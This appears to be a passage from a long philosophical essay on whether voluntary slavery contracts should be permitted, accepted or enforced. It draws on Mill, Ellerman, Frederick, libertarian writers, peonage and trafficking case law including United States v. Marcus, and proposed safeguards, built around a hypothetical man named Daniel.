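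Gerald Dworkin, an American philosopher, thought Mill's main concern was to protect a person's ability to make future choices. From this he derived the general principle that society may overrule people for their own good only to preserve a wider range of freedom for them, and he used it to defend compulsory seat belts and motorcycle helmets. Arneson (1980), in *Mill versus Paternalism*, sums up Dworkin's conclusion differently, as allowing restrictions that increase a person's ability to lead a rationally ordered life. The two versions could give different answers about Daniel. Slavery would narrow his range of freedom, but a man tormented by decisions might plausibly say his life would be better ordered with Ruth in charge.

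Pérez Salazar reports that Arneson has also objected that leaving people to their own choices is unfair to those who choose badly, even if everyone else gains. According to Pérez Salazar, Mill would probably answer that people who overrule others often do so for selfish reasons, and that people improve by learning from their mistakes. That is a good defence of most risky choices but a poor one of slavery contracts, because a slave who learns that he has made a mistake can do nothing about it.

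Fuchs, in a 2001 article on slavery and Mill's critique of paternalism, argues that Mill's position is utilitarian throughout, because he links autonomy conceptually to utility. Dworkin thought that Mill also needed a reason unconnected with happiness, since restricting people's freedom might sometimes make them happier. If Mill's objection is entirely utilitarian, Daniel can ask why it should apply to him, since he might be one of the few people whom slavery would make happy. The best utilitarian answer is that a court deals with many contracts and can't tell in advance which slaves will stay happy, which justifies a general rule against enforcement. Daniel would lose little under this rule, because he can stay if slavery makes him happy.

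Pérez Salazar thinks the debate about protecting people from themselves may have addressed the wrong question. Mill wrote that neither law nor public opinion would enforce the contract, not that anyone should forbid it. Society can likewise permit gambling and refuse to enforce gambling debts. This reading fits the wording of Mill's conclusion better than it fits his reasons, since he described the rule as limiting a person's power to dispose of his own life. But refusing enforcement is the part of the conclusion that his argument supports best. If a court turns Ruth away when she asks for Daniel back, he can still choose to serve her.

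### Labourers under contract

Most explanations of Mill's argument depend on slavery being permanent, but in his letters he also described temporary contract labour as slavery. In the nineteenth century, Chinese and Indian labourers, then known as coolies, contracted to work abroad for a fixed term, after which they could go home or settle. In two letters from early 1870, published in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVII*, Mill called bringing Chinese workers to America under contract to particular employers "a form of compulsory labour, or in other words of slavery", and wanted stringent laws against it. In an earlier letter to the American writer Henry George, which Pérez Salazar quotes, he even suggested making it a criminal offence to enter such contracts.

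If a contract that ends after a few years is slavery, the loss of liberty for life can't be Mill's only objection. Pérez Salazar suggests that Mill was also concerned about other people, because bound workers distort the labour market for free ones and owning people corrupts the owners. Both are reasons to interfere for the sake of others, which Mill always allowed.

The point about evidence may also explain the letters. If a labourer is bound for five years, his staying is no more evidence that the work is bearable than a slave's is. This would fit with *On Liberty*, where Mill, soon after discussing slavery, doubted whether any agreement, except one about money or its equivalent, should leave people with no liberty at all to withdraw. The letters are too short to show whether he had this in mind, and he may instead have distrusted the contracts because of how employers obtained them.

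### Marriage and enlistment

If Mill's argument ruled out every lifelong or irrevocable promise, it would rule out many that people value. His own example of a lifelong engagement in *Principles of Political Economy* was marriage. He thought the law should refuse to support such engagements when people can't competently judge the obligations they are taking on. If the law does hold people to them, he thought it should make sure that those people acted with foresight and deliberation, and should allow an impartial authority to release them for a good enough reason.

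Marriage in Mill's England came close to failing this test. A wife's property generally became her husband's, and if she left, he could compel her to return. Mill called her "not a forced slave but a willing one". A modern spouse who promises to stay until death can still divorce, so she doesn't give up all later use of her liberty. She may still owe something to people who relied on her promise. Mill thought parents who separate must weigh their children's interests, but he didn't think those interests always settled the matter.

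Enlistment is harder to defend in Mill's terms. A soldier in her second year can't resign, so her continued service is not evidence that she can bear it. But Mill's principle concerns interference for a person's own good, and armies hold soldiers to their terms mainly to protect others, who might die if half a unit left before a battle. No one would die if Daniel stopped serving Ruth. A soldier's term also ends, and the army can release her for hardship.

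### The right to run one's life

Sneddon thinks Mill and Dworkin chose the wrong value. In his view, freedom of choice matters because it serves autonomy, which can be shallow or deep. A choice, even of a cup of coffee, has shallow autonomy if the person wants the thing and also wants to want it. Deep autonomy means governing one's life by asking whether one's wishes are worth having and which values to judge them by, and acting on the answers. A patient who leaves every decision about her treatment to her doctor gives up some shallow autonomy, but if she recovers she will be better able to govern her life.

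Daniel would be giving up his right to deep autonomy, which Sneddon argues he can't do by signing a contract. A person's moral status depends on other facts about him, so it can't change unless some of those facts change. The right to govern one's life depends on the capacity to reflect on it, which in humans depends on the brain. Daniel will have the same brain the day after he signs, so he will have the same right. A state that let Ruth own him would treat two equals unequally without a reason, just as it would if she had kidnapped him.

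Richard Doerflinger argued that anyone who opposes slavery contracts to protect freedom must also oppose assisted suicide, since death ends all freedom. Sneddon replies that a person who dies loses the capacity for self-government, so no right remains for others to ignore, whereas a slave keeps the capacity and others deny him the right. To show that this denial matters apart from its effects, Sneddon considers freeing a dying slave. The man has almost no time to use his freedom, but freeing him still acknowledges a right he had all along.

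But people constantly waive rights without any change in their brains. A boxer has a right not to be punched because punches hurt and injure him, and they hurt just as much after he agrees to fight. He waives the right by agreeing. Daniel also agreed, by signing, so Sneddon needs a further reason why the signature can't alter Daniel's rights. Sneddon could reply that a boxer permits particular blows and still governs his own life, while Daniel is giving up his authority to permit anything at all. That difference makes Daniel's waiver much larger than the boxer's, but it doesn't show that the waiver is impossible.

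Sneddon also treats selling oneself as a shallow choice that conflicts with deep autonomy. That would be right about someone who sold himself on a whim, but Daniel has asked for years what kind of life is worth living and has decided on service, which looks like an exercise of deep autonomy. The conflict arises only if he later reaches a different answer and can't act on it. So the argument supports his right to go on reflecting much better than it discredits his first decision. It would support the same right for the laundry robot if the robot could question its own values.

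### Whether anyone can make such a contract

Other philosophers have gone further and argued that a slavery contract is impossible. Ellerman traces the idea to the ancient Stoics. Seneca wrote that a master controls a slave's body but not his mind. Martin Luther argued that rulers can force people to obey in word and deed but can't make them believe, and Spinoza concluded that nobody can give up the right to judge for himself, even by consent. In the eighteenth century Francis Hutcheson turned this into a general test, arguing that a right is alienable only if a transfer can really take effect and might serve some useful purpose. Daniel can transfer his car to Ruth but not his judgement, because he will go on judging.

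Kant held that no contract can end a person's rights over himself. Hegel explained this by arguing that a person can give up only things outside himself. He gives up a thing by withdrawing his will from it and letting someone else take it over, and he can't withdraw his will from his own power of willing.

Ellerman restates the argument without Hegel's vocabulary, using the example of a hired criminal. Suppose Ruth orders Daniel to burn down a neighbour's barn and he does. If he had really become her tool, only she would be responsible, as she would be if she had used matches. But a court would convict them both, because Daniel decided to obey. Under the slavery contract he can only obey, and obeying is something a person does. The contract therefore gives him the legal status of a thing while he remains in fact a person, and Ellerman thinks this mismatch makes it void, however freely Daniel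 agreed.

American slave law contained the same mismatch. One judge before the Civil War wrote that slaves were persons when they committed crimes and things when they tried to make contracts or perform other civil acts. Ellerman finds a similar fiction in the old English law of marriage, under which a woman lost much of her separate legal existence when she married, although she was as competent as before. He thinks a contract to become a slave would match the facts only in science fiction, if a computer in someone's brain let another person operate his body.

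This argument has the advantage of not depending on any defect in Daniel's consent. But if it succeeds, it also seems to apply to ordinary jobs, because an employee can't transfer her will to her employer any more than a slave can to a master. Many readers will resist that conclusion, though Ellerman accepts it and has written a book arguing for replacing what he calls human rentals with workplace democracy. Anyone who thinks employment contracts can be valid must either find a relevant difference between employment and slavery or reject the argument.

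### Guy and Doll

Frederick rejects it. On OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, he describes Guy, who has agreed to do as Doll directs and to let her use force or punishment if he doesn't. Guy knows that she will sometimes use him sexually and punish him for her own pleasure, which is partly why he chose her. Doll has no authority to order him to wrong anyone else, but she sometimes does it as a game, so that she can punish him when he rightly refuses.

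Guy has not tried to give Doll his power over his own actions. He has given her the right to direct them. He keeps his free will, and he uses it when he disobeys on purpose in order to be punished. This answers Spinoza and Hegel, who showed only that Guy can't transfer the power. The OUPblog post also replies to several arguments that it attributes to Jean-Jacques Rousseau, some of which Kant may have shared:

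- **A slave has no rights against the owner, so the owner has no duties under the contract, and there is no contract.** If a customer pays a courier in advance, he has no further duties to her under their agreement, but she still has to deliver his parcel.
- **Someone who gives up his freedom gives up moral responsibility, so he can't have a duty to obey.** This confuses the right to direct one's actions with free will. Guy has lost the right, but he still deserves praise or blame for what he does.
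- **The right to direct one's actions is essential to being human.** Young children, prisoners and some adults with serious mental impairments don't fully have it, and they are human.

The reply about the courier is weaker than it seems, because she can sue a customer who pays her with forged notes. Under the pure form of slavery, a slave who discovers that he was bought with forged notes has no right to complain to anyone. Frederick could answer that fraud makes the contract void, but then a court must be willing to hear the slave's complaint, which gives him at least one enforceable right. Children and prisoners are also imperfect examples. A parent must use her authority for the child's benefit and loses it when the child grows up, while Doll may use hers entirely for her own amusement.

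Even so, the distinction between a power and a right defeats the claim that nobody could make such a contract. Guy would still be a person who can commit crimes, and the law could recognise that. Ellerman's objection is decisive only against contracts that treat the slave as a thing for every purpose. He imagines a man who envies his neighbour's dogs and contracts to live as one, with walks and good meat, until the neighbour decides to have him put down. The neighbour would be guilty of murder, whatever they had signed. Frederick would agree, since the slavery he defends doesn't let the owner kill the slave.

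Guy is enslaved if Doll is allowed to keep him by force when he sincerely wants to leave. A reader commenting on the post objected that Doll doesn't own Guy because Doll can't sell him, but an owner can possess someone without being able to sell him.

Guy's habit of disobeying on purpose makes it hard to tell when he wants to leave. Suppose he refuses an order in March because he wants to be punished, then refuses another in June because he is miserable and wants to leave. He may use the same words both times, and Doll has a motive to treat the second refusal like the first because she enjoys punishing him. They could agree on a word that would end the arrangement and that Guy would never use in play, but Frederick would then say that they were only play-acting. Under a binding contract, Doll could punish Guy for either refusal, so she wouldn't need to tell them apart.

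### Selling what one owns

Even if the contract is possible, its defenders have to explain why it should bind. Nozick and the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson both thought voluntary slavery permissible, but Frederick notes that neither argued for it. The usual argument starts from self-ownership. If Daniel owns himself as he owns his car, he may sell himself. He may already hire himself out by the week, and James Mill, John Stuart's father, wrote that an employer differs from a slave owner only in buying labour for a limited period rather than all at once.

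Ellerman cites economists who have followed this reasoning to its conclusion, including Carl Christ, who told the United States Congress that private property and free contract would allocate resources in the best way only if people could sell or mortgage themselves. On this view, a ban on selling future labour prevents some deals that would benefit both sides. But a sale benefits Daniel only if he is roughly right, at forty, about what his freedom will be worth to him at sixty. He can't look that up as he could the price of a car, and Mill worried that nobody can competently judge such obligations in advance.

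Kershnar and Block defend slavery as a lesser evil, and one of their cases is a prisoner who prefers it to execution or life in prison. He has little liberty left to lose, so Mill's argument hardly applies to him. But the state has imposed all his alternatives. His case also doesn't help Daniel, who would be giving up a free life.

Libertarians, who generally oppose any interference with people who have harmed nobody, disagree about whether consent can make slavery legitimate. Block thinks historical slavery was wrong only because the slaves had not agreed to it. In his view, the same physical force that is a crime against a captive is legitimate against someone who sold himself. Other libertarians, including Murray Rothbard, Randy Barnett and George H. Smith, hold that some rights over oneself are inalienable. Ellerman quotes Smith's view that nobody can surrender such a right by any means,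 including consent, because it comes from our nature as rational and moral beings. Even Nozick reportedly said later in life that some rights should be inalienable, although he never developed a theory of them.

Both sides believe in self-ownership and condemn kidnapping, but they would disagree about whether Ruth may drag Daniel back when he tries to leave in the sixth year. Block would say she is enforcing a sale, while Rothbard and Barnett would say she is assaulting a man who still owns himself. Appealing to ownership can't settle this, because people own many things they can't sell, such as a seat on a flight booked in their own name, and the two sides disagree about whether a person is one of those things.

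The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius reasoned that if one man may enslave himself, a whole people may hand itself over to a ruler and keep no share of power. Defenders of democracy answer that citizens may delegate power to a government but must be able to take it back. Ellerman applies the same distinction to individuals. Daniel could let Ruth make every decision he dislikes making, from his meals to his savings, and end the arrangement whenever he chose. The political parallel is imperfect, because a people that gave up power forever would bind children who never agreed, while Daniel would bind only himself. But it does show that he can hand over decisions without giving up the right to take them back.

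### Five years but not a lifetime

Frederick's own position lies between Block's and Mill's. He thinks that every person has to discover what kind of life will fulfil her, by forming a guess and then living that way to test it. Other people may know her well, but they are guessing too. Some people may be natural slaves, by which he means that the most fulfilling life they could have is a slave's. Aristotle used the phrase to justify enslaving people against their will. Frederick rejects that, and doesn't claim to know whether natural slaves exist, but he describes five types who might:

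- the dutiful slave, who takes pride in serving, like the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*;
- the weak-willed slave, who wants to serve but needs someone to make him;
- the refractory slave, who finds his fulfilment in rebelling against a master;
- the anxious slave, who would accept worse decisions to be spared making them;
- the masochistic slave, who needs pain or humiliation.

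Daniel closely resembles the anxious type. Frederick thinks Daniel should have the opportunity to try slavery, since he can only find out whether it suits him by trying it or something like it. Daniel may not substantially damage other people's chances of flourishing in the process, but Frederick doesn't think voluntary slavery does. Feinberg had pointed to the public cost of policing such contracts and the distress they might cause onlookers. Frederick would make the parties pay for the policing, and he notes that interracial couples also distress some people, which is no reason to forbid them.

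He objects to a lifelong contract because someone who finds slavery fulfilling when young may find it unbearable later. Her owner could then continue his own experiment only by preventing her from trying anything else, which is the kind of damage Frederick forbids. A contract of up to about five years avoids this, because she goes free when it ends and can renew if it wasn't a mistake. The law could also require a trained challenger to question her before she signs. The ban on killing would deter murderers from becoming owners, and the rule that she give away her property beforehand would deter thieves.

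That rule about property creates a problem he doesn't discuss. When Daniel's five years end, he will have no savings, no recent employer and no home except Ruth's. If he renews, an examiner couldn't tell whether he has found his vocation or has nowhere else to go. A fund that Daniel could draw on only after leaving would help, provided Ruth couldn't touch it.

The other weakness is that if Daniel realises in the third week that he is not a natural slave, he must wait almost five years to act on it, even though he has his answer and gains nothing by continuing. Frederick admits this but considers the period relatively short and the wait unavoidable, because a slave who could leave at any moment would not really be testing slavery. Yet he also concedes that a fixed term makes his version less like slavery than the original, since an owner who hopes for a renewal may be less severe. As he has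 already given up some realism so that mistakes can be corrected, it isn't clear why he should choose five years rather than five weeks, or rather than letting the slave apply to an impartial authority for release, as Mill proposed for other lifelong engagements.

### The later Daniel

Frederick's reason for rejecting life terms depends on the passage of time. When Daniel objects to his slavery at sixty, he is not in the same position as when he agreed to it at forty. The case against the contract doesn't need the stronger claim that the two are different people, and that the younger had no more right to sell the older than to sell his brother. Taken literally, that claim would also mean that the older Daniel didn't owe the younger one's debts, which few people believe.

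Daniel's promise gives Ruth a claim against him. She may have turned down a good housekeeper because she relied on him, and he may owe her something for that, but money could meet that claim. Ruth will say that the point of a promise is to make an earlier wish count against a later one. But to keep Daniel himself, she needs a reason to think that his judgement at forty should govern his life at sixty. At sixty he knows from experience what it is like to be her slave, which at forty he could only imagine.

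People accept some commitments that bind them even if they later want to be released. In Homer's story, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until the ship has passed the Sirens, whose song lures men to their deaths. The table compares this with other cases.

| Commitment | What the later self can't do | What makes it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Ulysses at the mast | Steer towards the Sirens | He foresees the exact temptation, it passes quickly, and the sailors gain nothing by holding him longer |
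| Detoxification | Drink for a few weeks | He expects the craving and will probably be glad afterwards that the staff ignored it |
| A mortgage | Keep the house without paying | The lender can take the house but not the borrower |
| Enlistment | Resign in mid-term | Other people's safety depends on it, and the term ends |
| Five years of slavery | Leave before the end | The term ends, but the owner gains by holding him |
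| Slavery for life | Ever leave | None of these reasons applies |

Ulysses and the drinker both expect their judgement to get worse for a short time, and they expect to agree with their earlier decision afterwards. Daniel can't assume that every future wish to leave will be a lapse of this kind. Some may come from noticing that Ruth has become cruel, or that he is no longer afraid of making decisions.

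Ruth might argue that twenty years of taking orders will have damaged his judgement, so she should trust his younger self. That could be true, but she would be relying on harm she had caused by owning him, and her claim to keep him would grow stronger the more she had harmed him.

Frederick's weak-willed servant is the hardest case, because he asks in advance to be stopped from quitting. If he is right about himself, holding him for a night serves an aim he will still have in the morning. But a contract for life would let his master treat every objection he makes as the weakness he predicted. His master can tell a passing mood from a change of mind by waiting a little and asking again. If the servant wants to leave after a sleepless night in the laundry, his master could reasonably ask him to wait until the weekend. If he has slept well by Saturday and still wants to go, he is no longer asking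 out of tiredness.

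## How to answer the request

Daniel's request needs three answers, because the state, Ruth and a court would each be doing something different by honouring it. The state can let him serve Ruth for as long as he wants to. Ruth may accept his service, but she shouldn't become his owner. No court should make him stay. These answers stay the same even if his request passes every check. The checks still matter because Daniel could find it very hard to leave an arrangement he is legally free to end.

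### Permitting

A free country already permits most of what Daniel wants. He may cook Ruth's meals, hand her his wages, ask her permission before he speaks and call himself her slave. He may sleep in a doghouse if she agrees, like the man in Ellerman's example who envied his neighbour's dogs.

The state has to keep enforcing the laws against assault and false imprisonment inside Ruth's house, and send someone if Daniel calls. It should also ask where the two plan to live. Ellerman cites Betty's Case as an example of genuine consent. In 1857 the chief justice of Massachusetts held that Betty, an enslaved woman whose owners had brought her from Tennessee, was free to stay, but she chose to go back with them. Massachusetts only let her go, but Tennessee would have treated her as a slave even if she changed her mind. If Ruth means to take Daniel to a country where the police return runaway servants,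 an official who lets them leave is helping to enforce the arrangement.

The two of them can write their agreement down, since a written agreement can record limits as well as duties. But Furth-Matzkin and Sommers found that people tend to treat a signed contract as final even after fraud, so the first line of Daniel's agreement should state that he can leave at any time and that no court will hold him to the rest.

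### Accepting

Ruth can refuse for her own reasons. She may not want to direct another adult's life, or to become someone who can punish a man for oversleeping. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin used a similar idea to defend courts that decline to enforce grossly one-sided contracts, which lawyers call unconscionable. For example, a shop might sell a poor customer a fridge on credit, under terms that let it take back everything she has ever bought there if she misses one payment. Critics call a judge who won't enforce such terms paternalist, because he seems to be protecting the customer from her own decision.

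Shiffrin answers that the judge may have a different motive. He may decline to help the shop exploit someone, just as a neighbour might decline to help carry the furniture out, without thinking that the customer is a poor judge of her own interests. Ruth has an even stronger claim to refuse on this ground, since Daniel is asking her to be the owner herself.

A refusal can still be disrespectful. Shiffrin counts even a failure to act as paternalist if it rests on the belief that your judgement is better than another person's about something that is theirs to decide. So Ruth is being paternalist if she turns Daniel down because she thinks he doesn't know what is good for him. She can check her motive by imagining the same request from someone whose judgement she has always trusted. If she would refuse that person too, her objection is probably to being an owner. If she would agree, her objection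 is to Daniel's judgement, and she should tell him so instead of making up an excuse.

Shiffrin's argument doesn't justify a ban, because a judge who refuses to help the shop still leaves the customer free to keep paying. A state that prosecuted Ruth for letting Daniel cook would interfere with both of them, and would need another reason, such as harm to her children. The argument also depends on the bargain being exploitative, and Ruth might be generous. But by the time she asks a court to return Daniel, he is asking to leave, so the judge would be helping her hold him against his will, however much she had paid him.

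Another defence of these courts appeals to the limits on contract that people would choose if they were settling the basic terms of their cooperation. They would have good reason to reject agreements that one side obtained unfairly, for example by hiding a clause. It is less clear that they would reject an agreement only because its terms were harsh. Daniel has read every clause, so this defence gives a judge less reason to refuse Ruth than Shiffrin's does.

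### Enforcing

There is an economic case for holding people to their promises to work. Müller and Schmitz (2021) studied a worker who agrees to do a task later and then no longer wants to. In a one-off deal, it can be efficient to stop workers from signing away the right to quit, but in a longer relationship even the worker can be better off if she is able to sign it away. Daniel, however, would be promising to do anything Ruth might ever think of, not just one agreed task.

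In the United States, the Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 abolished slavery and "involuntary servitude". It did not mention voluntary servitude, but according to a legal scholar whom Ellerman quotes, Congress abolished both kinds with its 1867 Act against peonage, which is forced work to pay off a debt. The table shows how courts and one treaty have since treated people who agreed to their work, and includes one case that involved no agreement.

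| Case or treaty | What people had agreed to | What followed | Effect of consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Clyatt v. United States* (1905) | The ruling covers anyone who agrees to work off a debt | The Supreme Court upheld the 1867 Act, but reversed Clyatt's conviction for lack of evidence | Irrelevant once law or force keeps the worker there |
| *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) | A year's farm work, with part of the pay in advance | The Supreme Court struck down a law that in effect made quitting a crime | Insufficient; it could create a debt but not a duty to stay |
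| *Kunarac* (2002), Yugoslavia tribunal | Nothing; soldiers held women and girls captive in Bosnia | The appeal judges upheld convictions for enslavement | Not part of the definition, though it can be evidence |
| *R v Tang* (2008), Australia | Sex work in a Melbourne brothel to pay off large debts | The High Court restored the brothel owner's convictions for slavery offences | The same as in *Kunarac* |
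| *Chowdury v. Greece* (2017) | Picking strawberries for wages, which the employers then withheld | The European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had failed to protect the workers from forced labour | Insufficient; agreeing at the start doesn't make later work voluntary |
| Palermo Protocol (2000) | Whatever exploitation a trafficker intends | States must make trafficking a crime | Irrelevant if the trafficker used force, deception or another listed means, and always irrelevant for a child |

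*Clyatt* has the most useful distinction for Ruth, which is that someone who agrees to work off a debt isn't a peon as long as he can leave and face only a claim for money. If Daniel leaves in the sixth year, she may therefore ask a court for any advance he hasn't worked off, but she can't ask it to make him return to work. However, if the agreement made him owe £200,000 on leaving, he would be no freer than if she had locked him in, so her claim should never exceed what she advanced, less the value of his work.

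Alabama tried to evade the ban on peonage with a law that nominally punished fraud but let a jury presume fraud if a worker took an advance and left without repaying it. The Supreme Court held that the law forced people to work off debts under threat of a criminal sentence. An official should look for similar devices in Ruth's paperwork, such as a clause in which Daniel admits to theft if he leaves in clothes she bought.

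Slavery charges depend on which powers of ownership the master uses. In *Kunarac* and *Tang*, the prosecutors didn't have to prove that anyone was unwilling. Evidence of consent could still help to show whether the accused had an owner's control. For example, it would be hard to say that Ruth possessed Daniel if he came and went with his own key. But in a country that follows these rulings, Daniel's written request would not excuse Ruth. If she kept his passport, controlled his movements and treated him as hers to sell, she could be committing a crime even while he was still delighted with her.

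The forced labour and trafficking rules give consent more weight. The strawberry pickers had wanted their jobs, and they kept working partly because they would have lost their unpaid wages if they left. The Palermo Protocol disregards an adult's consent only if the trafficker used improper means, but one of those means is abusing a position of vulnerability. A master who got Daniel to give up his freedom in exchange for his daughter's insulin might be abusing his vulnerability.

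People who agreed can also end up with less protection. According to *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery*, discussions of trafficking tend to separate people who chose their work from those who were tricked or trapped, and the first group loses the support that victims receive. Daniel might assume, or hear from a police officer, that he can't complain about something he signed up for. Somebody should tell him before he starts that he will have the same claim to help as anyone else.

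### Consensual slavery and the Marcus case

Some couples already live as master and slave by agreement, usually as part of the sexual subculture BDSM (bondage, discipline, dominance, submission, sadism and masochism). In 2006 Dancer and colleagues published an online survey of 146 people, aged 18 to 72, who described themselves as slaves in full-time relationships. The owner's authority extended beyond sex to household chores, money, and morning and evening routines. The relationships were long-lasting, and the respondents found them satisfying. But they also exercised their own free will when it was in their interests, so their submission was less complete than the word "slave" suggests.

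A survey like this mostly reaches people who are content to describe themselves as slaves. People who had left in disgust, or whose masters read their email, were unlikely to fill it in. Cascalheira, Thomson and Wignall add in *A Certain Evolution* that the survey could have explored how couples negotiate consent and included the dominant partners' views.

Researchers interviewed both members of two couples, whom one of the researchers knew through BDSM networks in the south of England. Ava, who identified as a slave, could stop any activity by saying "red". Her rules were strict when she and her partner were alone and relaxed when children were around. The couples treated consent as something to renegotiate as moods and circumstances changed. But Ava had found it hard, especially at first, to say that she couldn't do something, because she wanted to please her partner and leave the decisions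 to him. Another participant, Teddy, said that he and his partner now hardly talked about consent and relied on body language. That may work for two people who know each other well, but an outsider could easily mistake frightened silence for this kind of unspoken consent.

In *United States v. Marcus*, an arrangement that began by agreement became forced labour. Jodi, who testified under her first name only, met Glenn Marcus online in 1998. He told her that he allowed no limits and no safe words. The trial judge (Ross, 2007) describes a petition she wrote before moving to Maryland to serve him. In it she begged to serve "completely, with no limitations", and asked him to ignore her if she ever begged for release. She still believed she could leave, because he had told her he never wanted a slave who didn't want to serve.

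In October 1999, nine months after moving, she told him she wanted to leave. He told her to shut up, and then hurt her more severely than he ever had. She testified that from then on she stayed only out of fear. The next month she heard him threaten another woman who wanted to stop serving him. He said he would send explicit pictures of the woman to her father and kill her godson.

In January 2000 Marcus sent Jodi to New York to build and run a website. She worked on it for eight or nine hours a day, and he took all the income. He punished her when the site earned too little, and he made her write diary entries for it saying she was satisfied with the punishments. In March 2001 she again said she wanted to leave. He told her she must first endure one final punishment, and after it she thought she had no way out.

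A jury convicted him of forced labour and sex trafficking in 2007. Congress had created the forced labour offence in 2000 in response to a 1988 Supreme Court ruling that "involuntary servitude" covered only physical or legal coercion. That case concerned two men with learning disabilities who worked up to 17 hours a day, at first for $15 a week and later for nothing. The newer offence is broader and also covers schemes to make a worker believe that someone will suffer serious harm if she stops. Members of Congress gave the example of a nanny whose employer leads her to believe that the children in her care will be harmed if she leaves.

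Marcus argued that the law was never meant for intimate relationships. Ross replied that the law requires a link between the threats and the work. A husband doesn't commit this offence by violence alone, but he does if he uses threats of serious harm to make his wife help run their bed and breakfast. Ross also told the jury that consensual physical restraint doesn't break the law, so the verdict did not make consensual BDSM a crime.

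Marcus's appeal mainly concerned timing, because much of his conduct came before the law took effect in October 2000. Wesley (2010), writing for the appeal court in *USA v. Marcus*, upheld the forced labour conviction because Marcus had treated Jodi in essentially the same way before and after that date. He sent the sex trafficking charge back for a possible retrial. He also held that the relationship's consensual start was no reason to overturn the forced labour conviction.

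Reason's *When Does a 'Slave' Become a Slave?*, written before that judgment, found plenty of room for reasonable doubt in the case because Jodi had stayed for years after she supposedly stopped consenting. But as Mill pointed out, staying is evidence of consent only if leaving is possible, and Marcus had responded with violence both times she tried to leave. It is harder to explain why she kept in touch with him until 2003, when she had her own flat. She said she wanted some control over how he used her pictures.

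Jodi's petition is very close to the promise that Frederick's weak-willed servant makes. Marcus had her written permission to ignore her pleas, and he ignored them. The jury still had to decide whether she ran the website willingly, whatever she had written before she moved in. *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* quotes Rothbard's argument that slavery is no longer voluntary if a willing servant changes his mind and his master keeps him by violence, as had happened to Jodi by late 1999.

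### Safeguards

Jodi had also been free to leave on paper, so Daniel needs more than a clause in an agreement that lets him leave. The harder it would be to leave, the stronger the precautions should be, as with the sliding scale for capacity.

A delay screens out requests with temporary causes, so it should last longer than the cause the examiner suspects. If Daniel becomes depressed every winter, the examiner should hear his request again in July. If she suspects Ruth's influence, a year away from Ruth is reasonable, and she should ask him at the start, in the middle and at the end whether he still wants to be enslaved. Virginia's Act of 1856 allowed a month, which was too short for much to change.

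Daniel also needs an adviser who works only for him. The adviser should meet him without Ruth, explain that his signature doesn't bind him, and help him keep a bank account, a passport and a set of keys that she can't reach. The adviser should also ask whether Ruth holds anything that Daniel would hate other people to see. If she has compromising photographs, Daniel shouldn't move in unless it's certain that she has destroyed them.

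An early rule about repeating the request comes from the rabbis' reading of Exodus in the Talmud. In Exodus, a Hebrew servant goes free after six years. If he declares that he loves his master, his wife and his children and will not leave, his master brings him to a door or doorpost and pierces his ear, and he then serves for ever. Because the verb "say" is doubled in the Hebrew, the rabbis ruled that he must say this twice while he is still a servant. They also read "for ever" as lasting only until the master's death or the jubilee, the fiftieth year, when such servants went free.

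This servant is better informed than Daniel, because he has already served for six years, and he chooses when he is free to leave. But under the same passage, if his master gave him his wife, she and the children must stay behind when he leaves. He may be refusing freedom to stay with them, which was probably Walker Fitch's reason in Virginia too. Having him repeat his choice wouldn't show whether he would still stay if his family could leave with him.

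A made-up example shows when a second examination is worthwhile. Suppose 10 of every 100 requests are sound. The first examiner passes 9 of those 10, but also passes 9 of the 90 unsound ones, so half of the passed requests are unsound. The table shows what happens to those 18 requests if a second examiner with the same error rates reviews them.

| | Sound requests passed | Unsound requests passed | Unsound share |
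|---|---|---|---|
| One examination | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| A second, with independent errors | 8.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| A second that misses the same hidden cause in 5 of the 9 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 40% |
| A second that misses the same hidden cause in all 9 | 8.1 | 9 | 53% |

In the last row, the second examination makes things slightly worse, because it rejects a few sound requests and catches no unsound ones. A second examiner who reads the first one's notes and asks Daniel the same questions will probably share her blind spots. For the same reason, asking a thousand copies of the laundry robot is no better than asking one. It would be better for one examiner to interview Daniel and the other to start from bank records and old friends. Both will still miss some causes unless someone changes the circumstances, as the relief test does for desperation.

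If Daniel is required to repeat his request, it has to be approved every time. Suppose he could instead apply again whenever an examiner turned him down. An unsound request with a one in ten chance of approval each time, independently of the other attempts, would have a better than even chance of being approved within seven attempts. A new application should therefore go to someone who can see all the earlier ones, and should explain what has changed.

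Someone who gains nothing either way should make the final decision. That rules out anyone Ruth pays and any official whose department would have to house Daniel if she didn't. Virginia's procedure failed this requirement because the state profited under the 1856 Act.

Reviews have to continue once the service begins. Medieval Scottish law let a free man give up his liberty in court, but according to *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* he could never recover it in his lifetime, so nobody had any reason to ask him again. Jodi's position changed within nine months, so an annual visit would have come too late. In the first year someone should see Daniel alone every month, away from the house. The visitor shouldn't rely on grateful letters, since Marcus ordered Jodi to write grateful diary entries. She should ask what would happen if Daniel left that night, and sometimes take him away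 for a week to find out.

### Meeting the wish without the ownership

Most of what Daniel hopes to get from slavery is available without it. The table gives some examples.

| What he wants | What Ruth could offer | How he could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A job and a room for life, which she may not withdraw without a year's notice | He resigns, and has savings she can't touch |
| Belonging | A place in the household, with a ring or a collar if he likes | He moves out, and may still come to dinner |
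| Service | Paid work, or unpaid service with a word that stops it | He uses the word or stops coming |
| Fewer decisions | Control of his meals, diary and spending | He cancels it with one letter to the bank |

Security looks like the hardest of these to provide. Frank Knight, whom Ellerman quotes, thought workers who could sell their future labour would be more secure "in the sense in which the slave has security". But a slave's security lasts only as long as the owner's money and goodwill. If Ruth promises Daniel a job for life and breaks her word, he can sue her, which a slave couldn't do. To protect him in case she goes bankrupt, she can buy him a small annuity now.

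Belonging needs more care, because Ruth can't promise to go on liking him. She can promise him a key and a place at the table, and if she later wants him gone, she can give him time to find another home. It would also help if he belonged to more than one group, such as a choir or his old card game, so that he wouldn't lose everyone he knew if he quarrelled with Ruth.

Frederick would object that an arrangement Daniel can end is only play-acting. The people whom Dancer and colleagues surveyed had never given up their free will, yet they described themselves as slaves and found the life satisfying. That is some evidence that people can get most of what they want from service while still being able to leave. It doesn't apply to someone who wants to be unable to leave for its own sake, or to Frederick's weak-willed servant, whom Ruth could at most ask to wait a few days before leaving.

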